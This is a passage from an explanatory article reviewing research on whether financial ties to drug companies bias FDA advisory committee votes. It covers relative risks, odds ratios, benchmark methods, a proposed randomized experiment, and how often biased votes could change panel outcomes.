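| To either | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) | 107.1 (95.4–118.8) | 116 |

The relative risks came from 39, 57 and 71 meetings respectively. All three were closer to 1 than in the original study, and none was statistically significant. Only the Monte Carlo test for competitor ties gave a significant result, with tied members again casting more yes votes than expected. If three of those 95 votes had gone the other way, the total would have been within the expected range. Since the simulation makes that range too narrow, this is weak evidence of a difference.

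The relative risk of 1.13 for competitor ties may be slightly too low, however. Ackerley and colleagues left out two meetings at which some tied members voted yes but none of their colleagues did. The relative risk for such a meeting is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. But the Mantel-Haenszel formula adds up the figures from all meetings before dividing, so the researchers could have kept both meetings in, which would have raised the relative risk a little. Its interval already started at 0.98, so the result is borderline, and small choices of method can determine whether it counts as significant.

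The original study's confidence intervals also look odd. More data should normally make an interval narrower, but Ackerley and colleagues' interval for competitor ties is almost twice as wide as Lurie and colleagues', despite covering three times as many meetings. If Lurie and colleagues' 18 meetings had been as informative, on average, as the 57 in the larger study, the interval around 1.20 would have run from roughly 0.94 to 1.53, which includes 1. Ackerley and colleagues reran the analysis on the original data and reported only very slight differences, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Until someone explains it, the original finding that competitor ties made a significant difference deserves less confidence than its narrow interval suggests.

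More than 40% of the votes in the larger study came from meetings also covered by the first, so it is not an independent check. It mainly adds a more precise estimate for sponsor ties. If members with disclosed sponsor ties had been 20% more likely than their colleagues to support the sponsor, an estimate as low as 0.85 would have been unlikely.

### Ties and influence the comparison can miss

The result for sponsor ties applies only to members whom the FDA allowed to vote. At the time of the original study, the agency automatically excluded anyone whose investments in an affected company exceeded $100,000 or 15% of their net worth, and it sometimes excluded people for other interests. More than 80% of the remaining consulting arrangements in Ackerley and colleagues' data were worth $10,000 or less. Members with much larger interests might have voted differently, but the data cannot test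 this because those members were excluded.

Both studies also counted all ties alike, so a member who had earned $2,000 for a lecture was treated the same as one with a $300,000 research grant. Some interests were too small to need a waiver, and some grants belonged to a member's university and involved no work by the member. If only large personal payments affect votes, including the other ties would hide much of the effect.

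Ties that members did not disclose would have a similar effect, because the researchers would have put those members in the comparison group. Lurie and colleagues asked the FDA for members' confidential disclosure forms under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency refused.

A tied member may also persuade colleagues who have no ties. Everyone at the meeting would then become more favourable to the drug, and comparing tied members with untied ones would show little difference. Lurie told the Los Angeles Times that a member without a conflict might be influenced by a neighbour who had one.

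To look for such influence, both studies tested whether panels with a higher proportion of tied members cast a larger share of their votes in favor of the drug. They found no statistically significant relationship. For sponsor ties in the larger study, the correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to −0.06 when unanimous meetings were excluded. These results are only limited reassurance because the test compares different meetings, so differences in drug quality can again distort the result. A panel with many tied members might have been too generous to a poor drug, and the correlation could still be close to zero if panels with few ties happened to review better drugs.

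### Did members vote against their own interests?

If members favoured the companies that paid them, sponsor ties should have made them more likely to vote yes and competitor ties less likely. Both studies estimated the opposite, and the FDA and Lurie disagreed about what this meant.

In website comments that Ackerley and colleagues quote, the FDA objected to counting every yes vote as a vote for the drug industry's interests. The agency argued that a consultant to a rival company helps that company by voting no. If votes were counted that way, it said, tied members tended to vote against their financial interests, and the study was evidence that those interests did not "taint committee votes". The FDA also objected to combining sponsor and competitor ties, since they should give members opposite incentives. Ackerley and colleagues adopted the agency's interpretation and found no evidence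 that ties increased votes for the companies involved.

The economist John Calfee of the American Enterprise Institute, a business-oriented think tank, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that leading doctors tended to put their reputations ahead of their financial interests. The newspaper noted that Calfee sometimes consulted for industry himself.

Lurie and colleagues offered three explanations that are less comforting for the FDA:

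- There were too few sponsor ties to detect an effect.
- The agency may have screened sponsor ties more strictly, leaving members with weaker ties to the sponsor than to its competitors.
- Any tie may be a sign of a favourable attitude to industry. A doctor who often works with drug companies may be more willing to support new drugs in general, whoever makes them.

The FDA was right that combining sponsor ties with competitor ties is a poor way to test whether members vote in the interest of the company that pays them. If sponsor ties raised support for a drug and competitor ties lowered it by the same amount, the combined result could show no effect. A combined figure can still help test whether people with industry ties are generally more favourable to new drugs.

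The agency had weaker evidence for its claim that members voted against their interests. Neither study found a significant difference in either direction for sponsor ties. For competitor ties, the claim depends on a borderline result and on the assumption that a rival's success always hurts a company's business.

A 2005 panel on the painkillers Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra shows why that assumption can fail. Members who had consulted for the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts, a relative risk of 1.66. The drugs competed for the same patients, but they worked in a similar way and the panel was considering the risks of all three, so a harsh verdict on one could have damaged the others. A consultant to one company might therefore have helped it by voting for a competitor's drug. Lurie and colleagues' results do not include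 this meeting because it took place after the period they studied and the FDA had classified it as a general meeting.

If members with industry ties had a pro-industry attitude, those with ties to the sponsor should also be more favourable than their colleagues, but both studies estimated that they were less favourable. Stricter screening could shrink the sponsor effect but would not by itself reverse it. The less favourable estimates could be due to chance, since the larger study's interval for sponsor ties extends to 1.10. Members may also lean against the sponsor after an official publicly announces their ties to it.

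Lurie later became an associate commissioner at the FDA. In testimony from CSPI (2024), a public health advocacy group he was then leading, he called the relationship "small".

### Data that could settle the question

The reason for any difference in voting matters to anyone choosing a panel. Ending a member's consulting contract before the meeting might help if the contract changes how she votes, but if it is only a sign that she thinks well of drug companies, she will probably vote the same way without it.

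Better data could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would need to separate members with ties only to the sponsor, only to a competitor and only to drug companies that the decision would not affect. They could then compare each group with colleagues at the same meeting who had no industry ties at all. The explanations predict different relative risks of voting for the sponsor:

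| Explanation | Sponsor tie only | Competitor tie only | Unaffected company only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members favour the company that pays them | Above 1 | Usually below 1 | About 1 |
| Ties are a sign of a pro-industry attitude | Above 1 | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Ties make no difference | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |

The last column covers payments from companies with nothing at stake, which give the member no direct reason to vote either way. If members with such payments still supported the sponsor more often than their colleagues did, their general attitude would be a more likely explanation than loyalty to a particular company.

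Neither study could make these comparisons. Members with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor appeared in both groups, and the official statements covered only interests relevant to the meeting. After 2002, the statements also almost never named the competitor, so outsiders could not check how closely its products competed with the sponsor's. A later study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. Researchers can now use the federal Open Payments database to look for payments to doctors from unaffected companies.

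Following the same people over several meetings would also help. In Ackerley and colleagues' data, about 1,800 members made 3,842 appearances, an average of just over two each. A member's general attitude stays the same from meeting to meeting, but her ties change with the product. If she is more favourable than her colleagues only when her client is the sponsor, the tie is probably affecting her vote. If she is more favourable at every meeting, her ties probably aren't affecting her vote, or at least not by making her loyal to one company.

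Even then, money could be part of the reason. A member who hopes for work from many drug companies may vote the same way as a colleague who sincerely likes new drugs. Comparing members' votes before and after they first accepted industry money could help distinguish the two. If a member voted just as favourably before her first payment, the payment probably didn't change her votes, although she may already have been hoping to be paid.

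## Finding which ties matter and separating bias from expertise

A doctor who advises only the company under review has one client to please, whereas a doctor who also advises two of its competitors has clients with conflicting interests and depends less on each. If researchers count both doctors simply as having a sponsor tie, they could miss an effect that exists only when the tie is exclusive, meaning that the panel member has no ties to the sponsor's competitors.

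### Members who work only for the sponsor

Pham-Kanter (2014) looked for such an effect in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*. She analyzed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings of FDA drug committees between 1997 and 2011. The votes covered 1,168 questions, whereas Lurie and colleagues had chosen one question from each meeting.

She analysed them with a logit model, which estimates how each characteristic of a member changes the odds of a favourable vote while holding the other characteristics in the model constant. In simplified form:

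ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (tie to sponsor only) + b₂ × (ties to sponsor and competitors) + other characteristics

p is the probability that the member votes for the sponsor, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each tie variable equals 1 if the member has that kind of tie and 0 otherwise. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power b₁ gives the odds ratio for members with exclusive ties compared with members with no ties.

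| Members' ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.04–2.14 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.77–1.75 |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6–15 |

The p-value is the probability of an odds ratio at least this far from 1 if the tie made no difference. The intervals in the last column are rough calculations from the odds ratios and p-values.

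If half of the members without ties vote for a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that about 60% of members with exclusive ties do. If 70% of the members without ties vote for it, the figure for exclusive ties is about 78%. Pham-Kanter has since put the difference at around 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask: Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened?*

The Milbank Memorial Fund press release *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* links certain ties exclusive to the sponsor with more votes in its favor: owning part of the company, serving on one of its advisory boards or steering committees, and giving paid talks for it. Consulting, the most common tie at 34% of all reported conflicts, is not among them. Members with ties to competitors showed no detectable bias.

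These results fit poorly with the theory that ties are just a sign of a pro-industry attitude, which predicts that members who worked for competitors would also be unusually favourable to the sponsor's drug. Loyalty to a paying client better explains the results for exclusive ties. But it also predicts that members with ties only to competitors would lean against the sponsor, which Pham-Kanter did not detect.

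Her conclusion that exclusive ties bias votes while shared ties do not goes beyond her data. Only the odds ratio for exclusive ties is statistically significant, but the two odds ratios do not differ significantly from each other. The odds ratio for exclusive ties is about 1.28 times the one for shared ties, with a rough 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.2, so shared ties could matter just as much. A regulator that used this study to justify relaxing its rules for experts with several clients would be relying on a difference that may be due to chance.

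The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Ackerley and colleagues, who found earlier that members with sponsor ties were, if anything, slightly less favourable than other members. Ackerley's sponsor group combined exclusive and shared ties, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Pham-Kanter's estimates for both kinds of tie are above 1. The two studies also cover different years and count votes differently. Golec and Cooper, economists whose study appears below, point out that one meeting in Pham-Kanter's data had 17 votes. Each member there could count 17 times, so a few meetings with many votes might have produced much of the result.

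### How much weight the advisory board figure can bear

If half of the members without ties vote for a drug, an odds ratio of 4.97 implies that 83% of the sponsor's advisory board members vote for it. This is the largest effect in any study of FDA votes described here, but it probably rests on very few people. The press release's list of the most reported conflicts goes down to 7% and does not include advisory boards. The figure also excludes board members who have ties to competitors.

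Judging roughly from the p-value, the estimate is about as uncertain as one based on only 20 to 35 independent votes. The actual number of votes may be higher, because one person's answers to several questions about the same drug are not independent.

Another reason the figure is likely to be too high is that Pham-Kanter compared several kinds of tie, each of which could be exclusive or shared. When researchers make many comparisons, the most extreme result is usually an overestimate, because chance helped to make it the most extreme. Another of her results shows how unpredictable small groups can be. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than members without ties to vote for the sponsor, though there is no obvious reason why speaking fees from several companies would turn someone against one of them.

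Even if the true odds ratio were only 1.6, at the bottom of the interval, support would rise from 50% to about 62%. An official choosing a panel would still have good reason to look closely at anyone who advises only the sponsor.

Payment is only one possible reason for such a difference. A company may invite someone onto its advisory board because she has already praised its drug. Once on the board, she may see trial data and hear the company's answers to objections months before her colleagues on the FDA panel do. If she helped design the trial, she may be reluctant to criticize it. She may also want to keep the position and the income. A ban on recent payments would address only this last reason. A member who helped design the trial would still be judging her own work after the payments stopped.

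### Studies of single committees and other kinds of member

Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee*, examined one committee from 1998 to 2018. In 34 committee votes on proposed uses of drugs, members cast 476 individual votes, 33 of them by members with ties to the sponsor. The odds ratio for sponsor ties was 1.18, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 2.39.

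Khan and colleagues concluded that conflicts were not associated with votes, but their interval for the odds ratio includes Pham-Kanter's estimate of 1.49, so the two results are compatible. With about 65% of the committee's votes in favour, a study would need more than 200 votes from members with sponsor ties to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.49, and this one had 33. It also combined votes from different meetings, so differences between the drugs could have hidden an effect or created a false one.

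Khan and colleagues suggest that they may have found no effect because their data include later years, when stricter rules could have reduced industry influence. That can't explain their result for sponsor ties. They report that no voting member had a sponsor tie from 2006 onwards, so all 33 votes by members with sponsor ties came from the earlier period.

Other researchers have looked beyond the direct financial interests that normally disqualify a panel member by law. In 2017 Xu and colleagues at the FDA published a study of appearance issues, such as a recent contract with the sponsor that has ended. Khan and colleagues report that a study of all the agency's committees from 2008 to 2014 found no association between conflicts and votes.

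Panel members with financial ties might vote differently from those without them for reasons unrelated to money, such as profession or experience. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) examined the votes of 536 members at 49 meetings and the 658,954 words they spoke. Members who were neither doctors nor biostatisticians were more likely to vote against approval, as were members who had voted at more meetings. Members who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority. The study did not analyse payments to members.

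Profession matters because doctors are more likely than most other members to have industry clients. Suppose 70% of doctors and 50% of other members vote for a device, whether or not they have ties. If nine out of ten tied members are doctors, 68% of tied members will vote for it. If only half of the untied members are doctors, 60% of untied members will. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the mix of professions. A researcher could remove it by comparing doctors only with other doctors, but tied and untied members may also differ in ways she doesn't know about or has no data on.

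### What the systematic reviews add

In their systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026) found 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 that met criteria set in advance. They describe the evidence that conflicts affect members' votes as mixed, with some studies finding no significant association.

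A mixed record like this could arise even if ties had the same effect on every committee, because large studies would tend to detect the effect while small ones like Khan and colleagues' would usually miss it. Counting the studies on each side is therefore a poor way to decide the question.

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) combined the numbers instead in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews*. Across the four types of document, financial conflicts were associated with more favourable recommendations of drugs and devices (relative risk 1.26, 95% interval 1.09 to 1.44). The results for each type were less precise. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports the same relative risk for clinical guidelines alone, but with an interval from 0.93 to 1.69.

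The combined interval makes chance an unlikely explanation, but combining studies does not correct a flaw they share. If companies tend to hire people who already like their products, every study that compares experts with and without ties will overstate the effect of money, and so will their average. Nejstgaard and colleagues stress this risk. An opinion piece also differs from a panel vote. Its author chose the topic and may have had no one to argue with, whereas an FDA panel member answers a question the agency wrote, in public, alongside colleagues.

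The same review found one study of a non-financial interest. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening. The study covered only 12 guidelines, and the 95% confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so the result is only suggestive. Radiologists earn money from screening, but they also know more about it than most doctors and chose to specialise in it. The study could not separate these influences, and research on FDA panels has the same difficulty.

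### Why tied members might vote differently without being biased

Suppose a disease has 100 specialists, of whom 60 think well of a new drug and 40 do not. The drug's maker hires 20 of them as advisers, and naturally prefers supporters, so it chooses 17 who like the drug and 3 who do not. All 100 then vote exactly as they would have without the money:

| | For the drug | Against | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
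| Company's advisers | 17 | 3 | 5.67 |
| Other specialists | 43 | 37 | 1.16 |

The odds ratio is 5.67 / 1.16, or about 4.9, which is almost the same as Pham-Kanter's figure for advisory boards. Hiring practices could therefore produce a difference of that size even if no payment changed a vote.

It may not matter much to a regulator choosing a panel whether the company won its advisers' support by paying them or picked advisers who already supported the drug. If 17 of the 20 advisers support the drug, a panel that includes many of them will be more favourable to it than the profession as a whole.

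The FDA's screening can distort the comparison in the other direction. *Disclosing the conflicts of interest of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee members* (2017) explains that the agency excludes many people because of conflicts but may admit a conflicted member when it judges that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. The conflicted members it admits are likely to have smaller interests than the people it excludes, and unusually valuable knowledge.

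The effects of expertise and financial ties are hard to separate because the same career brings both. A 2007 study for the FDA found that panel members with greater expertise were more likely to need waivers for financial conflicts. If such a member votes for a drug that her colleagues reject, she may be favouring a client, or she may have noticed something in the data that they missed. To tell which, researchers need a way to know whether her vote was right.

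### Using the FDA's decision as the right answer

In *FDA Advisory Committees: Conflicts of Interest and Voting Relative to Benchmarks* (2015), Golec and Cooper tried to separate bias from expertise by comparing panel votes with two outside standards for the right vote, the FDA's final decision and the judgment of investors. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, part of a law and economics centre at George Mason University that accepts corporate donations, published the paper.

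They used 416 drug decisions from 1997 to 2012. They argued that the FDA's scientists are a reasonable standard because these scientists evaluate many more drugs than any panel member does and receive no money from drug companies. If ties bias members towards approval, members with ties should vote more often for drugs that the FDA later rejects.

| Votes that disagreed with the FDA | No tie | Sponsor tie only | Competitor tie only |
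|---|---|---|---|
| When the FDA approved the drug | 24.2% | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| When the FDA rejected the drug | 27.0% | 16.7% | 21.8% |
| All decisions | 25.0% | 20.7% | 20.8% |
| Number of votes | 5,045 | 87 | 312 |

Members with ties disagreed with the FDA less often than members without them, whichever way the agency decided. Golec and Cooper found little evidence of bias and concluded that excluding members with ties might make panels worse.

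But the figures for sponsor ties rest on very few votes. The percentages imply that members with ties only to the sponsor cast 18 votes on drugs that the FDA rejected, and that 3 were in favour. If they had voted like members without ties, about 5 would have been in favour. A difference of two votes is not evidence for or against bias. Only the overall difference for competitor ties is statistically significant in the table.

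The benchmark also has a more basic flaw because the FDA sees the panel's vote before it decides. Golec and Cooper expect the agency to agree with most recommendations after reading them. A biased vote can therefore help cause the decision that later makes it look correct.

Suppose a panel of twelve votes on a drug that does not deserve approval. Five members have ties that lead them to support it. The other seven see its weaknesses, and only two of them vote yes. The panel backs the drug 7–5, and the FDA follows its advice. If votes are scored against the FDA's decision, the five tied members all count as correct and the five members who voted no count as wrong, even though the tied members caused the mistake.

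The FDA sometimes departs from its panels' advice, so the benchmark contains some independent information. If the agency always followed its panels, the test would measure only how often each member sided with the majority. The benchmark is least reliable when votes are most influential, which is also when bias would do the most harm.

A negative vote also counts as a disagreement if the FDA approves the drug years later because of new evidence, even though both decisions could have been right when they were made.

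The FDA's reviewers write their own assessment of a drug before the panel meets, so the vote cannot have influenced it. That would make it a better benchmark, but comparing votes with it would still measure agreement with the agency, which may be wrong. Patient outcomes after approval are more informative. Golec and Cooper describe a study by the political scientist Susan Moffitt that examined safety alerts and the FDA's most serious warnings for drugs approved between 1986 and 2009. Drugs that had gone to a panel before approval had fewer of these alerts and warnings, but they were more likely when the panel included members with conflicts.

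That result points the opposite way from Golec and Cooper's, but it is also inconclusive. Fields with many industry ties may also have riskier drugs. The method also can't detect a panel that wrongly rejects a good drug, because only approved drugs have a safety record among patients.

### Using share prices as the right answer

Golec and Cooper's other benchmark is how share prices react to the panel, which does not depend on the FDA's later decision. Share prices react mainly to surprises, so a panel biased towards approval should cause more and larger price jumps by supporting drugs that investors expected it to reject.

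The economists measured abnormal returns over five trading days around 322 panel decisions. They found that panels with tied members surprised investors less:

| Average abnormal return | Panels without tied members | Panels with tied members |
|---|---|---|
| After a favourable vote | +5.53% | +3.50% |
| After an unfavourable vote | −19.45% | −9.46% |

They interpreted smaller price movements as a sign that panels with tied members make decisions closer to those of informed outsiders. The difference was not statistically significant for favourable votes. Only 11 of the panels had ties exclusively to the sponsor, too few to conclude much about the kind of tie that Pham-Kanter found most important.

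A share price also reflects how investors expect the panel to vote, which may differ from how it ought to vote. If they know from experience that a committee is generous to drug companies, they will expect a favourable vote, and the price will barely move when it happens. Golec and Cooper consider this unlikely because about 80% of the members' conflicts became public only at the start of the meeting, but investors could predict the vote from the committee's past votes without knowing who had a conflict.

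Company size could also explain the pattern. One drug may account for most of a small biotechnology firm's value but little of a large manufacturer's, so the same surprise moves the small firm's shares much more. Large manufacturers probably also employ more consultants, which would put more tied members on the panels that review their drugs. Those panels would then cause smaller price movements even if their votes were no better. Golec and Cooper's models account for the year, the committee and the vote margin, but not company size.

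Their later article, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), found that the relationship between ties and votes changed direction depending on how broadly they defined a conflict. Neither benchmark can show that tied members are unbiased, because the FDA's decision and the share price may both reflect the bias.

### How a study of research grants separated bias from knowledge

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li measured bias and expertise separately at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score other scientists' applications for research grants. A reviewer who works on the same topic as the applicant may understand the proposal better, but she may also want her own field to get more money.

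These two influences leave different traces. Bias makes a reviewer more favourable to related applications whether they are good or bad. Knowledge makes her more favourable to the good ones and less favourable to the bad ones. The following invented figures give the chance that an application wins a grant:

| Reviewers | Weak application | Strong application | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
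| Unrelated to the topic | 15% | 25% | 20% | 10 points |
| Related, biased but no better informed | 20% | 30% | 25% | 10 points |
| Related, better informed but unbiased | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20 points |
| Related, biased and better informed | 15% | 35% | 25% | 20 points |

Bias raises the average, and knowledge widens the gap between weak and strong applications. Li's statistical model, slightly simplified, has a separate term for each:

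chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × related + d × (related × quality)

The term c measures bias, since it applies to related applications regardless of quality. The term d measures knowledge, since it is how much more closely funding follows quality when the reviewers are related. Comparing only the success rates of related and unrelated applicants would mix the two.

To use the model, Li needed a measure of quality that did not depend on the committee's decision. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), an earlier draft of the article, describes the measure she built from citations. NIH applicants usually apply with much of the research already done, and often publish it even if they don't get the grant. Li matched the title of each application with the applicant's articles on the same topic published within about a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them,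 and counted how often other scientists cited them. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications that had received the same score, and found no sign that funding itself had raised the measure.

Li counted a reviewer as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But better scientists get more citations, so having many related reviewers could just mean that the applicant is good. Li dealt with this by using the two types of seat on NIH committees. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence, partly because each is responsible for eight to ten applications per meeting, while a temporary member has one or two. The two groups have similar scientific records, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

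Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, one applicant might have been cited by one permanent member and another by one temporary member. Such applicants should be equally good on average, but the first has a more influential reviewer from her own field.

The draft covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 and reports evidence of both bias and knowledge. For a given total number of related reviewers, each additional permanent reviewer among them raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 3%, which would raise a 21.4% chance to about 22.1%. Decisions also followed quality much more closely when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area.

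Removing the influence of related reviewers would remove some bias but also some knowledge. Li estimates that it would lower the average quality of funded research by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Li's published article cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

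This conclusion relies on citations as a measure of quality, which can make some bias look like good judgment. If scientists in a field tend to overvalue its work, they will cite it too often as well as fund it too often. Li also notes that well-known researchers may attract citations simply because they are well known, although her comparison of permanent and temporary members should reduce that problem.

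The study supports caution about excluding every expert who is close to a subject, but it does not show that FDA panels need members with industry money. Li measured shared research interests, not payments, and NIH rules already barred reviewers who were the applicant's co-authors or colleagues from taking part. In her setting, knowledge and bias came from the same source, so the agency could not separate them. A drug regulator may be able to. If two specialists know a disease equally well and only one works for the sponsor, choosing the other removes the financial interest without losing knowledge. This is harder when every leading specialist in a disease has a tie.

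### A study that could answer the question

Applying Li's method to FDA panels would require three things the available records lack: many members with ties, a reliable measure of whether each drug deserved approval, and variation in ties that is unrelated to members' opinions.

Comparing votes before and after a change in the rules doesn't isolate the effect of ties. Golec and Cooper report that 70% to 90% of meetings included a tied member until 2008, when the figure dropped to 29% after Congress tightened the law. By 2010 it was 3%. But at about the same time, the FDA switched members from voting aloud, one after another, to voting electronically. Any change in the results could be due to either reform, or to differences in the drugs under review.

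An experiment could avoid these problems because it lets researchers set the conditions of the review instead of relying on an agency's records. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran their own grant review to measure how evaluators' closeness to a topic affects the scores they give.

For drug panels, researchers could recruit several hundred specialists, including some the FDA would exclude, and ask each to judge the same drugs from written evidence. The drugs would be real ones that regulators considered years ago, with their names and identifying details changed. Later trials would already have shown which drugs worked, giving researchers a benchmark that no panel vote had influenced.

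The researchers would also vary the sponsor's name at random, so that for the same drug, some specialists would see a company that pays them and others with the same kind of tie would see one that doesn't. Random assignment would make the two groups alike, on average, in knowledge and general attitude to industry. If specialists were more favourable when they saw a company that pays them, their relationship with it would be the likely cause. The researchers could repeat the comparison for advisory board members, consultants and people with several clients to find out which ties matter most.

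The later trial results would help separate bias from expertise, as citations did for Li. If tied specialists supported more drugs than untied specialists did, including drugs that turned out not to work, that would suggest bias. If they were better at telling effective drugs from ineffective ones, excluding them would make the panel's judgments less accurate, and the experiment could estimate by how much.

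Such an experiment could still miss some influences on a real vote. A specialist whose vote stays secret has less reason to please a client or protect her reputation. Some specialists would also recognise a famous drug despite the disguise. The FDA could study real panels as well by asking members to record their opinions privately before and after the discussion. If members without ties moved towards the tied members' position more often than the reverse, that would suggest an influence that comparisons of final votes cannot detect. But the tied members might have had better arguments, so the researchers would still need to find out later whether the drug worked.

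## Working out when biased votes change the result

A biased vote can change a panel's result only when the other members are evenly split. If nine of eleven members vote for a drug, any one of them could have voted against it and the drug would still have had a majority. The harm a member's conflict of interest can do therefore depends on how the others vote.

### An eleven-member example

Suppose eleven members vote independently, a majority decides, and each member has a 50% chance of voting yes. The panel then says yes half the time. Ten members can vote in 1,024 equally likely ways, and in 252 of those they split 5–5, so the eleventh member's vote is pivotal about 25% of the time. If she becomes biased, the effect on the panel is:

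change in the panel's chance of a yes = change in her chance of a yes × chance that the others split evenly

An odds ratio of 5, close to Pham-Kanter's estimate for members of the sponsor's advisory board, raises a panel member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 83%. The panel's chance of voting yes rises by a quarter as much, to about 58%. An odds ratio of 1.5, Pham-Kanter's estimate for exclusive ties in general, raises a member's chance to 60%. If three members have such ties, the panel's chance is about 57%.

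The same odds ratios have much less effect when the members already lean one way:

| Each member's chance of voting yes before any bias | Panel says yes: no bias | Three members with odds ratio 1.5 | One member with odds ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 58% |
| 65% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| 90% | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.98% |

In the last row, ten members split evenly only about once in 670 votes, so a biased vote can very rarely change the result. The middle row is close to the average share of yes votes on FDA panels, which was between 61% and 66% across the 813 questions from 1996 to 2014 that Newham and Midjord (2021) studied in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*

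Enlarging a panel reduces the effect of a single biased member, but increases the effect of bias if the proportion of biased members stays the same. On a panel of 33 instead of eleven, one member with an 83% chance of voting yes raises an evenly divided panel's chance of a yes to only 55%. But if nine of the 33 each have a 60% chance of voting yes, the same proportion as on the smaller panel, the panel says yes about 62% of the time, compared with 57% for the panel of eleven. The share of yes votes varies less by chance in a larger group, so a consistent lean is more likely to decide the result.

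Real panels are rarely as divided as the one in the first row. If eleven members each had a 50% chance of voting yes, the margin would be three votes or fewer 77% of the time. Urfalino and Costa examined 38 votes by six FDA drug committees between January 2005 and July 2007, and only five had a margin that small. Bias therefore changes results mostly at a small number of meetings.

An official choosing a panel cannot know the margin in advance, but can get some indication of it from the FDA's own review of the drug. Newham and Midjord found that members were about 10 percentage points less likely to vote the same way as the previous voter when the agency's reviewers had been negative than when they had been neutral. Agreement was highest after a positive review. The choice of panel members therefore deserves extra care when the agency's staff doubt a product.

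### Recounting without the tied members

To check whether members with conflicts of interest changed a result, researchers have removed those members' votes and recounted. Lurie and colleagues did this for 76 panel votes and found that none would have switched between favourable and unfavourable. But only 43 of those panel votes included a member with a disclosed conflict, so the recount could not have changed the other 33.

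Ackerley and colleagues repeated the test on 139 votes that did include members with ties, and seven results changed. In a 2013 report, the Searle Civil Justice Institute did the same for panel decisions on 416 drugs from 1997 to 2012 and found that five results changed. The periods overlap, so some meetings may appear in both studies.

| Result with tied members → result without them | Ackerley and colleagues | Searle Civil Justice Institute |
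|---|---|---|
| Favourable → unfavourable | 1 | 0 |
| Favourable → tied vote | 2 | 0 |
| Tied vote → unfavourable | 1 | 2 |
| Tied vote → favourable | 1 | 1 |
| Unfavourable → tied vote | 2 | 1 |
| Unfavourable → favourable | 0 | 1 |

The changes were rare and went in both directions. Most were to or from a tied vote, so their importance would depend on the rule that triggers a decision. If a product needs a majority to pass, a tie is the same as a defeat. Under that rule, if the members with conflicts of interest had been removed, three products in Ackerley and colleagues' data would have lost their majority and one would have gained a majority. In the Searle data, two products would have gained a majority and none would have lost one.

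Only one favourable result became unfavourable, a May 2007 vote on FluMist, MedImmune's nasal spray flu vaccine. The FDA's vaccine committee voted 9–6 that the benefits would exceed the risks for children aged 12 to 59 months with no history of wheezing. For the recount to reverse that majority, at least four of the nine yes voters must have had ties.

The members' ties were to MedImmune's competitors, so they voted against those companies' apparent interests. The recount shows that their votes changed the result, but it doesn't show that they were biased.

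A recount also leaves empty seats, whereas an agency that excluded these members would probably have replaced them. Suppose four of the yes voters had ties and none of the no voters did. Removing the four leaves a 5–6 vote, so FluMist loses the recount. But if four new members voted yes at the same rate as the remaining eleven, it would still have won a majority about one time in four.

### Why removing members shrinks the margin

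Lurie and colleagues also reported that removing members with conflicts of interest would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Most of that imbalance could be an arithmetic effect of removing votes rather than a sign that those members had increased support for the drug.

If a panel of twelve votes unanimously for a drug and three members have ties, removing them changes the result from 12–0 to 9–0. The margin falls by three votes although the tied members voted exactly like everyone else. Ackerley and colleagues therefore counted the meetings with and without unanimous votes:

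| Members removed | All votes: margin less favourable / more favourable | Divided votes only: less favourable / more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to the sponsor | 49 / 19 | 19 / 18 |
| Ties to a competitor | 80 / 28 | 35 / 19 |
| Any tie | 91 / 36 | 38 / 27 |

Excluding unanimous votes removes the imbalance for sponsor ties. Some imbalance would remain even without bias, because yes votes are more common than no votes. If a panel votes 8–4 and one member chosen at random leaves, the margin shrinks two times out of three. Comparing the percentage of yes votes before and after the removal would avoid this problem, since a unanimous panel stays at 100%.

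### The 2005 vote on painkillers

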